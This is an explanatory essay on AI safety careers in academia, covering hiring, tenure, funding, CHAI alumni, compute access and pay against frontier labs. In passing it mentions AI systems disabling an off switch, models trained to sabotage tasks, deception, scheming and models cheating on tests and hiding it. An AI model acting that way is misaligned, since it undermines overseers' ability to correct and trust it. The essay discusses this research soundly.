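# Pursuing AI safety research as a university professor

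## What a faculty job in AI safety involves and how people are hired

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from pursuing goals that nobody intended. Much of it takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits, government institutes and universities also do some of it. At universities, a professor normally leads each project.

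A professor who works on AI safety holds an ordinary academic post, usually in computer science. *AI safety technical research*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists several examples. Stuart Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Max Tegmark each lead a group at MIT, and Jacob Steinhardt's group is in Berkeley's statistics department. Few academics publicly focus on safety, but many more do relevant work under other names, such as interpretability (working out why a model does what it does) or backdoor learning (the study of hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

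### The job

Professors lead small research groups. They pick the questions, raise the money and supervise the PhD students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a PhD) who run most of the experiments. They also teach courses and do "service", which means sitting on the committees that admit students, hire colleagues and manage the department.

Job adverts give a fair idea of what the work involves. The University of Maryland's *Assistant Professor, Associate Professor, Professor* requires applicants to show that they could build an independent research programme and that they care about teaching and mentoring. Texas Christian University's *Faculty Positions*, which advertises two posts, also requires the ability to win outside funding. Professors hired through NYU's *Job Openings* teach at every level from undergraduate to doctoral.

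An American university generally pays a professor's salary for the academic year, but the professor has to find outside funding for much of the cost of students' stipends, travel and computing. This means writing grant proposals year after year, and a research group without grants shrinks. Tenured professors still have to raise money, teach and serve on committees.

### From PhD to tenure

In the US, the route to a faculty job starts with a PhD, which takes four to six years. Admission to good programmes is competitive. 80,000 Hours says that an applicant to a top-20 machine learning programme probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

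Many people then do a postdoc. The Computing Research Association surveys PhD-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada every year. The *Faculty Growth & Attrition* part of the survey gives the previous positions of 218 assistant professors (the most junior tenure-track rank) hired in 2025. Of these, 38% came from a recent postdoc, 34% from another university and only 17% straight from a PhD.

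A department that wants to hire first forms a search committee and defines its task, according to Worcester Polytechnic Institute's *Faculty Search Resource Guide* (2026), a handbook for deans and committees. Adverts mostly appear in the autumn for jobs that start a year later. Applicants for the autumn 2027 post in Grinnell College's *CS Faculty Hiring*, for example, had to apply by 2 October 2026 to be sure of consideration before the first round of interviews. Applicants send a CV, a research statement, a teaching statement and letters of recommendation. First-round interviews are typically short and by video. The committee then invites a handful of candidates to campus, where each gives a research talk and spends a day or two meeting the faculty.

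A candidate who receives an offer negotiates a start-up package, which pays for students, equipment and computing until the group's first grants arrive. In computer science, the package is typically several hundred thousand dollars, according to *Fall Jobs Post 2025* (2025), the yearly job-market forecast on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity.

The professor then starts on the tenure track, a probationary period that usually lasts five to seven years. At the end, colleagues and outside experts review the professor's teaching, research and service, and the university either grants a permanent job or ends the appointment. WPI (2026) cited all three criteria when it announced promotions or tenure for 37 professors in March.

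There is little good data on how often professors fail to get tenure. Computer scientists who discuss the question tend to think that most tenure-track professors at top universities get it, with guesses of around 80%, and that the hardest part is getting hired. If that's right, a junior professor can reasonably spend some of the group's time on questions that colleagues find odd. Spending all of it on such questions would be risky, because someone in the field has to vouch for the work.

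British universities mostly have no tenure track. A new lecturer normally gets an open-ended contract with a period of probation, and PhDs are shorter, usually three or four years. The University of Oxford is advertising two posts at associate professor or professor level that are open to people directly from a PhD. Each comes with a tutorial fellowship at a college, which includes undergraduate teaching. Applications close on 16 December 2026, with online talks in February and interviews in March.

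Canada is much closer to the American model, with a tenure track and the same ranks. An advert for an assistant professorship at Calgary, sent to a mailing list at Aalto University (2026), invites applications from people who have a PhD or have nearly finished one. The main difference is that professors in Canada apply to Canadian federal research councils for funding, which has become a bigger advantage since American funding grew less certain in 2025.

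### What 80,000 Hours advises

In its career review, 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, from contributors, who carry out the work. Professors are one kind of research lead. 80,000 Hours thinks lead roles probably have more impact in general, but that a person's fit for a role matters more than which role they choose.

The case for leading research is not by itself a case for becoming a professor. The vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but people also become leads at companies by starting as contributors, and at some large labs the line between contributor and lead is blurry.

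80,000 Hours guesses that safety jobs pay less in academia than at companies and nonprofits. Its review puts median pay for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area at $222,000 in 2020 and says AI jobs often pay more, but it gives no figure for professors.

Parts of the review are out of date. Its 2022 estimate that around 300 people worked on technical approaches to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) is a poor guide to how neglected the field is now, and it was imprecise even then, with a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time workers. The salary figure is six years old. The review also says there probably aren't university courses on AI safety yet, but several universities now teach them.

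The advice that most needs testing is about timelines, or estimates of how soon AI will become powerful enough to transform society. 80,000 Hours thinks this could plausibly happen by the end of the 2030s, but advises people not to give timelines much weight when deciding whether to do a PhD. It argues that fit varies so much between people and roles that it probably matters more than the delay, and that uncertainty in the forecasts further reduces the expected harm from delay. A PhD student can also do useful research along the way, and can drop out fairly easily if the outlook changes.

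This holds up reasonably well for the PhD on its own, but less well for someone doing it to become a professor. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. After a two-year postdoc, they would start a research group between 2033 and 2035, see their first PhD students graduate between about 2037 and 2041, and get tenure between 2038 and 2042. Much of what a professor can do and a PhD student can't would therefore happen near the end of the period that 80,000 Hours has in mind, or after it.

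Good fit can outweigh a lot of delay. Suppose someone would do three times as much good in a professorship as in a company job they could take now, but only if the professorship starts before AI has transformed the field. Call the chance of being too late *p*, and ignore any good they do on the way. The professorship is the better choice when 3 × (1 − *p*) > 1, so *p* must be below two thirds. With a tenfold advantage, the threshold rises to nine in ten. Counting useful work during the PhD would raise it further. Even so, 80,000 Hours' advice depends on timelines more than its wording suggests, and someone who is nearly sure that AI will transform society by 2032 should probably not plan on a faculty career.

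The work itself may also change before a student finishes. The University of Oxford has added to its current advert a note for candidates about the growing use of AI in mathematical research.

### The job market in 2025 and 2026

The number of posts that universities advertise is a rough measure of demand. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute has tracked these adverts for over a decade, and his *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2024) reports 865 tenure-track openings at 423 institutions. According to the jobs site Academic Jobs, nearly half of the tenure-track computer science posts advertised in 2026 are in AI-related fields.

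Departments in the CRA survey tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303. When posts at any level stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned the offer down (46% of responses). Failure to find a suitable person made up only 21% of responses. Departments may mostly pursue the same few candidates, who get several offers each while many others get none. That would explain why people still describe these jobs as hard to get.

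CRA's *Doctoral Programs* reports 2,198 computing doctorates in 2025, roughly seven for every assistant professorship filled. Many of those posts went to people who already worked at another university. If the 218 hires with a known origin are typical, there were about thirteen new doctorates for each post that went to a recent PhD or postdoc. This ratio overstates the competition somewhat, since many graduates don't want to be professors and some find posts abroad or at colleges outside the survey.

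Most new AI PhDs go to industry. In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada (63%) took industry jobs and 145 (32%) took academic ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Industry's share was down from 77% in 2022, which Stanford HAI takes as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. But the academic jobs include postdocs, and the trend may already have reversed. Among new PhDs in all of computing, the academic share peaked at 40% in 2024 and fell to 33% in 2025 in the American departments that CRA follows from year to year.

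In October 2025 the blog Computational Complexity described hiring freezes at many American universities, which faced long-term budget problems as well as federal cuts to research and student funding. A new $100,000 fee for H-1B work visas also made foreign faculty and postdocs more expensive to hire. The mood among junior researchers worsened accordingly. AAU, an association of American research universities, reported on a survey in which 76% were satisfied with having pursued a PhD or neutral about it, down from 92% six months earlier.

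Universities hire professors partly to teach, and new enrolments in computer science fell by 12.9% at bachelor's level and 15% at doctoral level in 2025, according to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The number of assistant professors in the departments it tracks fell by 6.6%, and the higher ranks shrank too. Across all subjects, however, the number of tenure-track faculty rose by 7% that year, as Higher Ed Dive reported. Computing departments still expect to have 11.5% more assistant professors next year, which looks optimistic given the hiring freezes and the fall in enrolment.

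A safety researcher mostly competes for general faculty posts. NYU invites candidates from all research areas, and Maryland particularly wants people in cybersecurity and computer systems, which could suit someone who studies attacks on AI models. Safety funding can help after the hire. Some funders support students who want to work on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours advises those students to tell professors that they bring their own funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large private funder of the field and the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. A professor with access to donors like this is less exposed to federal cuts than colleagues are, but more dependent on what a few donors want.

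### Which university to aim for

Safety researchers disagree about where to look for a post. Some recommend a rich university that is strong in mathematics but weak in computer science and is spending money to catch up. A growing department has more openings, and its first safety professor would face little competition for students and get more invitations. There would still be able undergraduates to recruit, since undergraduates rarely choose a university for one department. Others would also look for a capital city, for access to policymakers, or strong neighbouring departments to collaborate with.

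The main objection to joining a lower-ranked department is that it attracts weaker PhD students, and a professor with weak students gets less research done. Good students go where the good faculty are, which brings in grants and then more good faculty. Even a wealthy university can spend for years without managing to attract them. Safety may be a partial exception, because people who already want to work on it will sometimes follow a particular supervisor to a university they would otherwise have ignored. A department's rank therefore matters less if the professor can recruit from outside the usual pool. David Krueger, a safety professor who argues for the academic route, has his own cut-off for which universities are good enough.

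Few candidates have several good offers to choose from. Even the average computer science PhD from Berkeley or MIT probably can't get a post at a top-25 department. People who advise would-be professors warn that most applicants overestimate their chances. They also stress luck, since two equally able postdocs may take on equally risky projects, and the one whose project works gets the job. The bleakest warnings come from bioengineering, where companies compete less for researchers than they do in AI. They may therefore be too pessimistic for computer science, though the ratio of doctorates to posts suggests they are roughly right.

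Someone whose only faculty offer comes from a much weaker university could instead take a postdoc at a top-five department. They would stay among strong collaborators but start their own group a year or two later.

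## How professors train researchers and enlarge the field

Much of a professor's contribution comes from the work of their students and postdocs, both in the group and after they leave. This makes the job a form of field-building, which means increasing the number, skill or standing of the people in a research field.

Training researchers begins with choosing students. PhD applicants in the US usually apply to a department, and professors pick the ones they want to supervise. Well-known safety professors have many applicants to choose from. On his faculty page, Dylan Hadfield-Menell asks prospective students to fill in a form instead of emailing him, and explains that he gets too many enquiries to meet people outside the normal admissions process.

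Each student needs about five years of funding, and outside fellowships help a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has supported PhD students at MIT and Berkeley. Jagadeesan, a Berkeley student, held an Open Philanthropy fellowship from 2021 to 2025. Students with their own funding can more easily work on questions that the group's grants don't cover.

Teaching students to pick good problems probably takes longest. A new student typically works on a problem the professor suggested, and should be able to propose and defend their own project by the end of their training. The professor also helps them find a job, mostly by writing recommendation letters and introducing them to people who are hiring.

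### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell was already one of the best-known people in AI when he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. More than 1,300 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, according to CHAI's *Our People*.

The centre started with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, which explained in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* that it wanted to help establish AI safety as a field. It hoped that a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and move into it, and that a well-funded group at a major university would make the topic a normal part of machine learning. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers.

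Russell thought a fully funded centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year. A renewal in January 2021 added $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Together with the earlier grant, that comes to $17.5 million over roughly ten years, or about $1.75 million a year. CHAI also had other donors and smaller grants from the same funder, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy for graduate students and postdocs.

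According to Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022), CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, roughly 25 PhD students and a staff of 5 by April 2022. It also had branches at Michigan and Cornell.

CHAI's best-known placements came around 2020. According to CHAI, Rohin Shah went to DeepMind, Jaime Fernández Fisac to Princeton and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to MIT, although Hadfield-Menell didn't start until July 2021. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists four more students who finished in the year to April 2023. Michael Dennis joined DeepMind, Andrea Bajcsy became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation he had co-founded. Paria Rashidinejad took a postdoc at Berkeley and by February 2026 had teamed up with two researchers at the University of Southern California to work on AI safety (Tang, 2026).

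Two of Russell's students are among this year's PhD graduates from Berkeley's AI research lab (BAIR, 2026), and both are going to companies. Niklas Lauffer is joining Google DeepMind and Hanlin Zhu is joining OpenAI.

CHAI's alumni page lists 15 former PhD students, but it is incomplete and some of the jobs it gives may be out of date. Adding Bajcsy, Rashidinejad, Lauffer and Zhu brings the total to 19. Eight went to companies (six to OpenAI or Google DeepMind), five to nonprofits and five to universities, and one runs a start-up. Several of those at nonprofits now bring others into the field. Dan Hendrycks, for example, founded the Center for AI Safety, which had more than a dozen employees when TIME profiled him in 2023.

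Not all of this is a gain for safety. One of the 19 went to the self-driving car company Cruise, and Zhu studies how to make language models reason better, which is at least as useful for building powerful AI as for making it safe. CHAI also can't take full credit for people who would have done similar work without it.

Hadfield-Menell, for example, is a graduate who now trains others. He began his PhD in 2013, three years before CHAI existed, and moved towards safety while at Berkeley. In 2016 he and his advisers defined a game in which a robot tries to help a human but has to learn what the human wants from the human's actions. In 2017 they showed that a robot that can disable its own off switch is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is uncertain how good the possible outcomes are.

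Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor and runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Stephen Casper, one of his PhD students there, had earlier worked with CHAI, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen CASPER* (2025). Casper is now an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School, where he can supervise researchers himself. About thirteen years passed between the start of Hadfield-Menell's PhD and Casper's professorship, which is fast for academia but slow compared with recent progress in AI.

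### Jacob Steinhardt's group

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley is smaller than CHAI and works more directly on language models. (Steinhardt also runs Transluce, a nonprofit research lab.)

As a student there, Alexander Pan moved from studying unintended behaviour towards interpretability. An early paper, from 2022, examined what happens when designers give an AI system a slightly wrong goal. A 2024 paper with Steinhardt and two of his other students, Erik Jones and Meena Jagadeesan, looked at language models that cause more harm as they react to the effects of their earlier outputs. Pan's latest paper with Steinhardt, which appeared at a major conference in 2026, describes training a model to answer plain-English questions about a language model's internal activity. Pan's thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, is listed in Berkeley's *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026).

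Pan now works on safety at xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* lists Jones as Steinhardt's student, and he was a researcher at Anthropic by April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025). Steinhardt and Dawn Song together supervised Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety.

Alex Wei, who wrote papers with Steinhardt as a student, is a less clear case. *Paradigms and Robustness* (Wei, 2024) describes how research on robustness (whether a model still behaves well on unusual or hostile inputs) motivated him to join the OpenAI team behind o1, an early reasoning model. Wei thinks reasoning could make models much more robust, but it has also made them much more capable.

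These are too few people to calculate a placement rate from, and those with prominent jobs are the easiest to trace. Some students of safety professors work mainly on other topics. For example, Jagadeesan, whom Steinhardt supervised with Michael Jordan, mostly studies competition in markets for AI models and online content.

### What a new group would add by 2032

Suppose a professor starts in September 2027 with two PhD students and admits two more each year, and every student finishes in five years. The group does 2 student-years of work in its first year, 4 in its second and 6 in its third, which makes 12 by September 2030. By September 2032 the total is 30, and the first two students graduate. After that the group does 10 student-years of work each year.

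For someone choosing a career, the important measure is counterfactual impact, the difference the choice makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. If half the students would have done safety work anyway, the professor has added only half as many researchers to the field as if none would have.

| By September | Student-years of work | If half would have done safety work anyway | Graduates so far |
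|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2030 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 2032 | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| 2035 | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| 2037 | 80 | 40 | 12 |

Halving slightly undercounts the professor's contribution, because good supervision also helps students who would have worked on safety anyway. If it makes their work 20% more valuable, the professor adds 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 18 student-years by 2032. But new students take courses and make beginners' mistakes, so a student-year is worth less than a year from an experienced researcher. Many new professors also can't recruit before they arrive. If the first students come in September 2028, the totals fall to 6 student-years by 2030 and 20 by 2032, and nobody graduates until 2033.

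How much a professor enlarges the field depends on whom they admit, because some students would have entered it anyway. Shah started his PhD on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs) and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI mattered. Without a safety group in the same department, he might well have finished his thesis on the original topic. Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, was already studying in 2016 how AI systems might change their own goals, and would probably have entered the field anyway. A professor who admits only committed safety researchers will find them easier to supervise but will change fewer careers.

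Most of the benefit in the first ten years comes from work that students do during their PhDs. By September 2037, the group has done 80 student-years of research, while its graduates have had time for only 30 years of work. People with short timelines should therefore judge a professorship mainly by the research the group would do, and less by what its students might do after graduating.

### MATS and other faster routes

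Students don't need five years to start doing useful research. The MATS programme pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors for around three months, with an extension for some. A mentor who took four people twice a year from September 2027 would have mentored 40 by September 2032, when the professor in the example has two graduates. Together, the 40 would have done only about 10 years of work during the programme, compared with 30 by the professor's group, but most of them would already have spent years in other jobs.

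MATS is usually the better choice for someone who can already program and run experiments and who wants to help with a well-defined project. It's less clear that MATS's three months are enough to learn to run a research programme. A PhD student has time to pick a bad problem, realize it a year later, and try again. There is little good data on how people from the two routes compare, and any comparison would be hard to interpret because many people do both.

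Professors can also mentor at MATS. MATS profiles Jacob Steinhardt as one of its mentors and says that Casper offers participants more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. Filan became a research manager there. MATS needs people who can judge research, and some of them come from PhD programmes.

Universities can also run their own short programmes. CHAI has taken interns since 2017, and Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 over two years for their stipends, software and computing. Beth Barnes, from the first group of interns, later founded METR, which tests what frontier models can do. A professor who only supervises PhD students is probably passing up some of the cheapest ways to train researchers.

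### Graduates who join frontier labs

If the best students go to OpenAI and Google DeepMind anyway, a professor may seem to be training researchers for rich companies for free. Industry's pull is certainly strong. Of the 23 Berkeley graduates who told BAIR what they were doing next this year, only five were going to universities, and one of those was also joining Amazon.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on what they do there. Shah went to DeepMind's technical safety team, and Sam Toyer, another former student of Russell's, joined OpenAI's model safety team. They work with systems that no university can train, and their companies can use their findings directly. Someone who values safety work inside frontier labs should be pleased with these placements.

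Training researchers is worth less if they end up mostly making models more capable, or if the lab that hires them would otherwise have hired someone equally good. When a lab has a fixed number of safety jobs, one more qualified applicant adds only the difference between that person and the runner-up. Training is worth more when labs and nonprofits have posts they can't fill, or when graduates create jobs for others, as Gleave and Hendrycks did.

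### Publication incentives

Students need papers to get jobs, and professors need them to win grants and tenure. This can push a group towards problems that have a standard benchmark and that it can finish before the next conference deadline. It is harder to get a paper out of a question such as how to oversee a system much smarter than its overseers, so a student may sensibly avoid it.

Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) deliberately sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences. Russell argued that solutions are irrelevant if everyone ignores them, and believed that these papers had helped make safety respectable within AI. That seems plausible, and it would be hard to attract students to a field that other computer scientists dismissed. But the policy also favours work that mainstream reviewers like.

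Some important work does well under these incentives. In 2023 a team that included several CHAI researchers published a simple way to beat Go programs that were far better than any human. Russell described the strategy as too silly for a person to fall for. The result made a good conference paper, and it showed that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

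The incentives are weakest for tenured professors and for students with their own fellowships. A junior professor can give each student a low-risk project alongside a riskier one, though this leaves less time for the riskier one. Frontier labs have a similar problem, since a company has reasons to prefer work that helps its next product.

### Automated research

AI can now do some of the work that PhD students do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do safety research at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

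AI agents lower the value of training someone to run experiments on a problem that somebody else has defined. An agent can try many methods quickly when there's a score to improve, and it doesn't need the five years of funding that a PhD student does. Much of a student's work in the first two years consists of such experiments.

Choosing what to work on has been harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

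With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would typically score within about five points of 50%, so even the 60% is weak evidence of any skill. The gap between models and humans is harder to attribute to luck. But agreeing with experts is different from being right about which research will matter, and judging by the 77%, the experts seem to disagree often among themselves. TASTE also tests only today's models, and it would be rash to assume that AI will still be bad at judging research in 2032, when a student who starts in September 2027 will graduate.

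For now, automation probably makes a good supervisor more useful and a routine PhD less useful. A student with a team of agents can test far more ideas than a student could a few years ago, so it matters more to know which ideas are worth testing. But people have mostly learned this by running experiments themselves and seeing which ones fail. A professor who starts a group in 2027 will need to let students use agents from the beginning while making them do enough of the work by hand to notice when an agent's result is wrong.

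## Compute, pay, speed and independence at universities and at frontier labs

### Compute and model access

A professor who starts a safety group in 2027 will have a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's computing power. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Celia Ford, Transformer, 4 December 2025). Princeton's shared AI cluster started in 2024 with 300 GPUs, which was a lot for a university. Public supercomputers are bigger, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol with about 5,400 GPUs, but researchers from all over Britain compete for time on it. In the US, the National AI Research Resource began offering academics time on government and company machines in 2024.

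Professors can also rent GPUs. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour (prices vary a lot), $500,000 rents about 23 GPUs for a year. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs provides the same number of GPU-hours in two hours.

However, most safety experiments don't involve training a frontier model, so the gap matters less than it seems from these figures. AI agents are affordable too. Michael Parekh (2026) estimates in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* that a 36-hour research run costs about $1,250 at the highest list prices. A group with $50,000 could pay for 40 such runs.

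University researchers can't buy access to a lab's newest models. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, 2026) points out that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the best publicly available ones. The gap could widen. Axios reported in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think their strongest internal models can't be safely released, and that both companies are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use.

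For safety research, model access often matters more than computing power. Researchers need to study a model's internal workings, training or unreleased versions, as well as send it questions. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, give academics some of this access. Even Anthropic used small open models for its August 2026 experiment with automated safety researchers.

| Question | What a researcher needs |
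|---|---|
| What could a mathematical theory of safe AI guarantee? | No large model |
| Where does a model represent a concept, and does changing that part change its behaviour? | An open-weight model |
| How easily can someone remove a model's safeguards by retraining it? | An open-weight model |
| Can a monitor catch a model trained to sabotage its task? | An open-weight model, plus paid access to a stronger one |
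| Which stage of training made a commercial model deceptive? | The lab's training data and intermediate versions |
| Is an unreleased model dangerous? | Access from the lab before release |
| Does a safety method still work in a frontier training run? | The lab's computing power and staff |

The main weakness of open-weight research is that a result from a small model may not hold for a much larger one with different training. Most open-weight models also come without their training data. Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities built with their national supercomputing centre, is an exception. Its developers released the data and documented how they built it, so outsiders can study how training shaped the model.

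A job at a lab doesn't guarantee good access either. Transformer reports that access varies within companies and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, still describes access as a major advantage, especially for testing dangerous capabilities and for learning to oversee systems smarter than people. But it also notes that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs, which adopted them later. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the design of safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to get around them.

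### Pay

The best data on pay come from a study that matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that, in 2015 dollars, top-1% earnings rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million by the end of the study in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia.

The pay gap is smaller for most people. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. A professor who would otherwise earn $180,000 could therefore expect about $293,000.

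These figures cover all kinds of AI researchers and miss most of the recent boom. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that by June 2025, technology companies were offering some new AI PhDs high six-figure or even seven-figure pay. Safety researchers at frontier labs probably earn more than the study's averages, but the most extreme offers are a poor guide to their typical pay.

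PhD students give up the most pay. According to Transformer, the average computer science stipend is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A student on $45,000 would be comparing that with a salary of about $225,000, plus shares in the company.

Researchers accept lower pay for some kinds of freedom. Industry research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20% less than comparable jobs that forbid it, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. If moving to industry raises pay by 63%, a professor who stays in academia gives up about 39% of the industry salary. That is about twice the discount for being able to publish, so the professor would also have to value things like tenure, teaching or the choice of research questions.

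People who join a lab to reduce risk may find it hard to give up the high pay when they think they should leave, especially if part of it comes as shares that they receive only if they stay. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) advises them to keep enough savings to be able to quit, and points out that they can donate much of what they earn.

### Professors leaving for industry

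Pay and computing power have drawn many professors into companies. The Atlantic counted more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article about AI's effect on universities. The article also reports that, in the study of 42,000 researchers, those under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as those over 40, and about 70% of the people who moved were still at companies five years later.

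Many of this year's departures are officially temporary. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which draws on reporting by The Information. He said it would be very hard to go back to poorly equipped graduate students after using a lab's resources. Outside computer science, Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, is also worried about losing faculty, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

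The public loses some research when professors leave for industry. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that researchers published 65% fewer papers a year after a permanent move and patented much more. This drop overstates the loss to safety if the company uses their unpublished findings to make its own models safer, though other labs can't use findings they never see.

### Speed

Critics of academic research usually complain that it's slow. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, took submissions in May 2025, announced its decisions in September and met in December. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

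OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 about three weeks apart in late 2025, according to Transformer's weekly briefings. A paper about the first model would have been out of date before any conference could review it.

Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint before peer review is finished, so most people who care about a paper have read it by the time of the conference. The slower parts of academic work are raising money, recruiting students and writing the paper. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend months on any of these.

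Labs have a bigger advantage in getting a safety method into use. An outside researcher needs someone at the company to read the paper, believe it and change what they do. A lab's safety team can take the idea straight to the people who train the next model. This access matters most for methods that only work during training, and less for tests that a regulator or an outside evaluator could run.

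Speed also has drawbacks. A paper described in Transformer compared research on scheming (AI systems secretly working against the people who use them) to studies of ape language fifty years ago, when researchers read too much into what they saw. A small group of people who know each other and agree that AI is dangerous could make the same mistake. Outside reviewers should help prevent this, although some now have ChatGPT write their reviews.

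A professor can partly avoid the speed problem by choosing questions that will outlast the current models. For example, "Does training a model not to cheat teach it to hide cheating?" should still be worth answering several models later, whereas "Does this model cheat on this test?" quickly becomes outdated.

### What a professor can say that an employee may not

A professor normally doesn't need the university's permission to publish a paper, criticise an AI company by name or tell legislators that AI development should stop. An employee of a frontier lab may need approval for all of these.

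One former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of retaliation, described publication review there as an "enormous apparatus". Policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than accuracy. The review also affected what people chose to study, because they didn't want to spend months on something they might not be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

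This evidence is thin and covers one company, but it fits what others report. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Nitasha Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish (*Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, 2026). Carson didn't name the companies. He now chairs a political group that Anthropic helps fund, so he has no obvious reason to make AI companies look worse than they are.

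One lab employee who replied to *Reasons for and against* described a "shocking amount of research freedom", but thought their experience was unusual. Policies also differ between teams. When the post appeared, Anthropic's interpretability team generally kept unpublished work to itself, while its alignment science team collaborated more with outsiders.

Employees can also discuss risk in public. In September an OpenAI safety researcher spoke about how to prevent more incidents with rogue AI (Forlini, 2026, *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*). Staff at frontier labs have signed an open letter asking the US to build the means to pause or slow AI development. Jack Clark of Anthropic says the company publishes findings even when they are bad news about AI. The restrictions probably matter most when a result is specific, unflattering and about the employer's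 own product.

A lab's limits on what its staff can say may continue after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' shares to pressure them into agreeing not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI ended this after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours warns that a lab could still find ways to pressure former staff.

### What academics depend on

Academic independence has limits too. Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor who trained in Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, told Tiku that the prospect of a job at a lab can narrow what academics study and recommend. He said most people on the floor of his old MIT office had at least some thought of one day working for Anthropic. In May he publicly promised never to work for a Big Tech company. Few junior researchers will want to rule out the best-paid jobs in their field, and a PhD student who hopes to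 join a lab has a reason to soften any criticism of it.

Safety professors also rely on a small group of donors. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI, at universities and elsewhere, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. A professor who depends on Coefficient Giving's grants is less independent of the industry than one with only government money, though these ties don't show that the grants favour either company.

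Donors can also influence a field by choosing which topics to fund. Dan Hendrycks has called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations in detail) "misguided", and blamed it partly on Anthropic's leadership and the grantmakers around the company. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that "there is free pizza", students need advisers and funders need grant recipients.

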